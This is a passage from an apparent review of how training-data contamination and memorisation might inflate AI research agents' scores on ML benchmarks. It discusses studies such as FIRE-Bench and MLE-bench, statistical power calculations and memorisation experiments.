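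If Malena's code were as similar to human code as human solutions are to each other, at least about 2,300 pairs should have crossed both thresholds by chance, so zero is oddly low. Malena probably writes in a different style from Kaggle users. In that case, the check would miss a method that Malena remembered and rewrote in its own style.

A more direct test is to compare agents' results on old and new competitions. *KompeteAI* (Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 15 old competitions from MLE-bench and 11 from 2024 and 2025, using Kaggle's real leaderboards. The agents won a few medals on the old competitions and none on the new ones. Memory could explain the difference, but so could stronger human competitors, who had almost the same tools as the agents in the recent competitions.

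Differences in scoring can also look like contamination. MLE-bench often has to make its own test set from the public training data, because Kaggle has not released the real one. RD-Agent, an agent running on o1-preview, won medals in four of the 15 old competitions under MLE-bench's scoring but only two under Kaggle's. Anyone who compared MLE-bench scores on old competitions with Kaggle scores on new ones would therefore see a drop even if the agent remembered nothing.

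*CoMind* (2025) tested its agent on eight competitions that were still running, so there were no final winning solutions to remember. This is a cleaner design, but eight competitions is a very small sample.

*AgentGA* (2026) accepts that its Kaggle scores include the effect of any public knowledge the model already has. It compares agents built on the same model, so both have had the same exposure to that knowledge. This makes the comparison fairer, though one agent's harness may still be better at getting the model to use what it remembers.

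### FIRE-Bench's comparison across the cutoff

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can rediscover the findings of published ML papers. It gives the agent a research question and the data but withholds the original paper's experimental design and conclusions. One question is how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long text. The published finding is that accuracy is highest when the information is at the start or end.

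An AI judge breaks the agent's conclusion into separate claims and compares them with the paper's. Precision is the share of the agent's claims that are correct, recall is the share of the paper's findings that the agent recovered, and the score, here multiplied by 100, combines them:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Since older papers might simply be easier, Wang and colleagues rated each task for the complexity of its design and analysis and for how much it depended on careful controls. They then compared tasks from before and after the training cutoff within each difficulty level. These are the average F1 scores on all 40 tasks for two models in the same harness:

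| Model | Difficulty | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | Easy | 64.6 ± 8.7 | 42.1 ± 21.4 |
| o4-mini | Medium | 28.7 ± 11.5 | 33.7 ± 14.7 |
| o4-mini | Hard | 12.2 ± 5.1 | 20.1 ± 12.9 |
| GPT-5 | Easy | 61.8 ± 17.2 | 61.6 ± 0.0 |
| GPT-5 | Medium | 38.6 ± 17.7 | 31.7 ± 22.6 |
| GPT-5 | Hard | 18.2 ± 12.6 | 22.5 ± 9.4 |

If memory helped, models should score higher on tasks from before the cutoff. On easy tasks, o4-mini clearly did, but on hard tasks both o4-mini and GPT-5 did better after the cutoff, with GPT-5 rising from 18.2 to 22.5. Wang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for older tasks, which they say suggests but does not prove the absence of a strong contamination signal.

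The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations between tasks. They are large because some papers' findings are much easier to recover than others, even at the same difficulty level. Each task's average is also uncertain, because it comes from only three runs. On one task, GPT-5 averaged 33.3 with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what scores of 100, 0 and 0 would give. The table shows "± 0.0" where only one easy task came after GPT-5's cutoff, even though GPT-5's three runs on that task had a standard deviation of 33.6.

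Based on the published scores for each task, GPT-5's hard-task averages appear to cover nine tasks from before the cutoff and six from after it. If so, the 95% range for the difference runs from about 9 points in favour of the older tasks to 17 in favour of the newer ones. Memory could have accounted for nearly half of the 18.2 points, and the comparison might well not have shown it.

Still, remembering a paper's main finding doesn't guarantee a good score. The title of one of the papers states that language models cannot yet correct their own reasoning. That paper came out months before GPT-5's cutoff, but the GPT-5 agent averaged only 26.7 on the task.

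### When the cutoff date misleads

Having more tasks would not fix every problem with this kind of comparison, because questions can get easier over time and hide the effect of memory. *Test of Time* (2025) generated questions from preprints published over 26 months and found that some models scored higher on questions from after their cutoffs. One possible explanation is that the growing number of preprints includes more trivial papers, which lead to easier questions.

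Material published after the cutoff may also contain older material, because new software projects and new ML papers often reuse old code. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined 580 software projects created in late 2023, a period that overlaps little with the models' reported training periods. For each of three models, its detector flagged between 68 and 82 projects as probably included in the training data, when chance alone would produce about 29.

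In other cases, both groups of tasks are too new to have been in the training data. *ResearchBench* (2025), which tests steps in scientific discovery such as forming hypotheses, compared scores on its full set of 2024 papers with scores on those published after July 2024. The scores were close, which the paper takes as evidence that the benchmark avoids contamination. But GPT-4o's cutoff was October 2023, so both groups were new to that model and similar scores were to be expected.

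### How many tasks would it take?

Suppose an agent succeeds on 55% of the tasks it may remember and 45% of equally difficult new ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a benchmark needs this many tasks on each side:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With p₁ = 0.55 and p₂ = 0.45, the result is 7.84 × 0.495 / 0.01, or roughly 390 tasks on each side.

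Most ML research benchmarks are far smaller than that, from ResearchGym's five tasks to FIRE-Bench's 40. Even MLS-Bench, which is unusually large, has only 140. The same formula gives the smallest difference that a benchmark would probably detect:

| Tasks on each side | Difference it would detect 80% of the time |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 53 points |
| 20 | 40 points |
| 37 (half of MLE-bench) | 31 points |
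| 100 | 19 points |
| 390 | 10 points |

LiveCodeBench could detect contamination in DeepSeek's model with about 40 problems per period because the model's score dropped by about 60 points. ML research scores are unlikely to fall that far, since an agent that remembers a method still has to make it work. The average drop will also be smaller if the model remembers only some of the older tasks. For example, if it remembers half of them and gains 20 points on each, its average score on the older tasks rises by 10 points.

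Partial credit reduces the number of tasks needed. GPT-5's scores on FIRE-Bench's 30 core tasks had a standard deviation of 23 points. With that much variation, detecting a ten-point difference takes about 83 tasks in each group. Comparing only tasks of similar difficulty reduces the number further. If the standard deviation among hard tasks is 12 points, about 23 hard tasks in each group would be enough to detect the same difference, but FIRE-Bench seems to have had only nine in one group and six in the other.

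### What better statistics can recover

Repeating each task is the simplest way to get more out of a small benchmark. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the variation between tasks from the variation between runs of the same task. With n tasks and K runs of each,

variance of the average score = (variance between tasks + variance between runs / K) / n

More runs per task reduce only the second part, the variance between runs. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, which makes the variance between runs twice the variance between questions. Under that assumption, three runs per task would reduce the number of tasks needed from 390 to about 217, and ten runs would reduce it to 156. No number of runs could reduce it below 130. The total number of runs on each side would rise from 390 to about 650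 with three per task and 1,560 with ten.

Comparing results on the same tasks can help much more. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models tested on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding questions. If the analysis ignores that both models answered the same questions, a difference has to reach about 11 points to be significant. Matching the results question by question and averaging over many runs reduces that threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

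If an agent attempts both the original and a disguised or altered version of each task, its results can be compared task by task. For pass/fail results, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where the two versions give different results. If the agent passes only the original version of 15% of tasks and only the altered version of another 5%, about 155 tasks would be enough to detect this ten-point difference. A comparison of older and newer papers can't use this method, because the tasks are different.

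The altered version has to be as hard as the original, though, and it has to make the memory useless. Most ML variants don't make it useless, because the same recipe still works. Generating many variants of a few tasks doesn't help much either, because their results tend to be correlated. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. ResearchGym's 39 sub-tasks come from only five papers, so they provide much less evidence than 39 independent tasks would.

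Mixed-effects models, a standard statistical method for repeated measurements, can combine results from many AI models and tasks. A simple version is

score = model's ability + task's difficulty + m · seen + random variation

Here "seen" is 1 if the paper appeared before the AI model's cutoff and 0 otherwise, and m is the average boost from having seen it. The reanalysis of GSM-Symbolic also adjusted for each problem's difficulty, and much of the apparent evidence of memorisation disappeared.

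This method needs AI models with different cutoffs. Papers published between the cutoffs of Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, for instance, could help only Opus 4.7. If Opus 4.7's lead were larger on those papers than on papers from after both cutoffs, memory would be a plausible explanation. With 20 papers in each group and a lead that varies by 15 points from paper to paper, the comparison could detect a boost of about 13 points. If all the AI models had the same cutoff, it would be impossible to tell statistically whether the older papers were easier or the models remembered them.

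Researchers can also make a null result more convincing by deciding in advance how large a boost would matter. If they choose five points, the whole plausible range for the boost must lie below five. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such limits. The earlier method it adapts also included positive controls, cases with a known effect that the test should detect. As a positive control for MLE-bench, researchers could train an open model on the winners' posts for half of the competitions. If the model's scores on those competitions rose but the familiarity test still detected no effect, its earlier null result would mean very little.

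### Are long tasks harder to memorise?

To study memorisation, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small language models from scratch on web text deliberately mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the 5,000-problem test set from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems with worked solutions. Ten copies or fewer made little difference to the scores, but around 100 copies raised them almost to the maximum. When the researchers changed the wording or the numbers in the problems, scores fell back to almost zero because the models had memorised the text without learning the mathematics.

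To recite a solution, a model has to get every token right. Schaeffer and colleagues approximate the chance of reproducing a solution of T tokens as

P(T) ≈ exp(−E · (T − 1) − A/(1 − α) · (T^(1−α) − 1))

E is the part of the error that remains however much of the solution the model has already written. A and α describe an additional error that shrinks as the solution continues. If E is 0.01 and the additional error is negligible, the model's chance of reciting a solution falls exponentially with length, from 37% for 100 tokens to 0.005% for 1,000.

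This does not hold for heavily contaminated models. For them, E is close to zero, and if α is above 1, the chance of success levels off instead of falling towards zero as solutions get longer. With A = 0.1 and α = 1.5, it never drops below about 82%. In the experiments, length had almost no effect on these models at low temperature, where a model nearly always chooses the most likely next token. At a temperature of 1, where it chooses more randomly, these models' scores fell by a factor of up to 40.

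Verbatim recall may matter less in long ML research tasks, and knowledge of methods may matter more. An agent can't recite a whole run from memory, because the run may contain thousands of lines of code and experimental results that depend partly on chance. But it can remember a useful method, which may take only a sentence to describe and still work when the data change.

But an agent doesn't have to reproduce the whole run from memory. A short script or a few settings may be enough to win a Kaggle medal, and popular notebooks may appear many times in the training data. An agent can also run partly memorised code and use the error messages to fix it, whereas the MATH models had no chance to correct their mistakes. The largest of those models had only 344 million parameters, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so today's much larger models may be able to reproduce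 far more.

The idea that methods matter more is also uncertain. In ResearchGym, a description of the hidden method helped the GPT-5 agent on one task but not on another. Current agents are better at engineering, so they would probably benefit more from the same knowledge, but the GPT-5 results don't show how much.

A training experiment could compare the two kinds of memory. Researchers could train one copy of an open model on the winning code for a set of ML tasks, a second on prose descriptions of the same methods, and a third on unrelated text of the same length. They could then test all three on the original tasks and on versions with new data, with time limits of one hour and one day. If the inference is right, the copy trained on code should lose most of its advantage over the third copy on the new data and have a smaller advantage under the one-day limit, while the copy trained on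 descriptions should keep its advantage.
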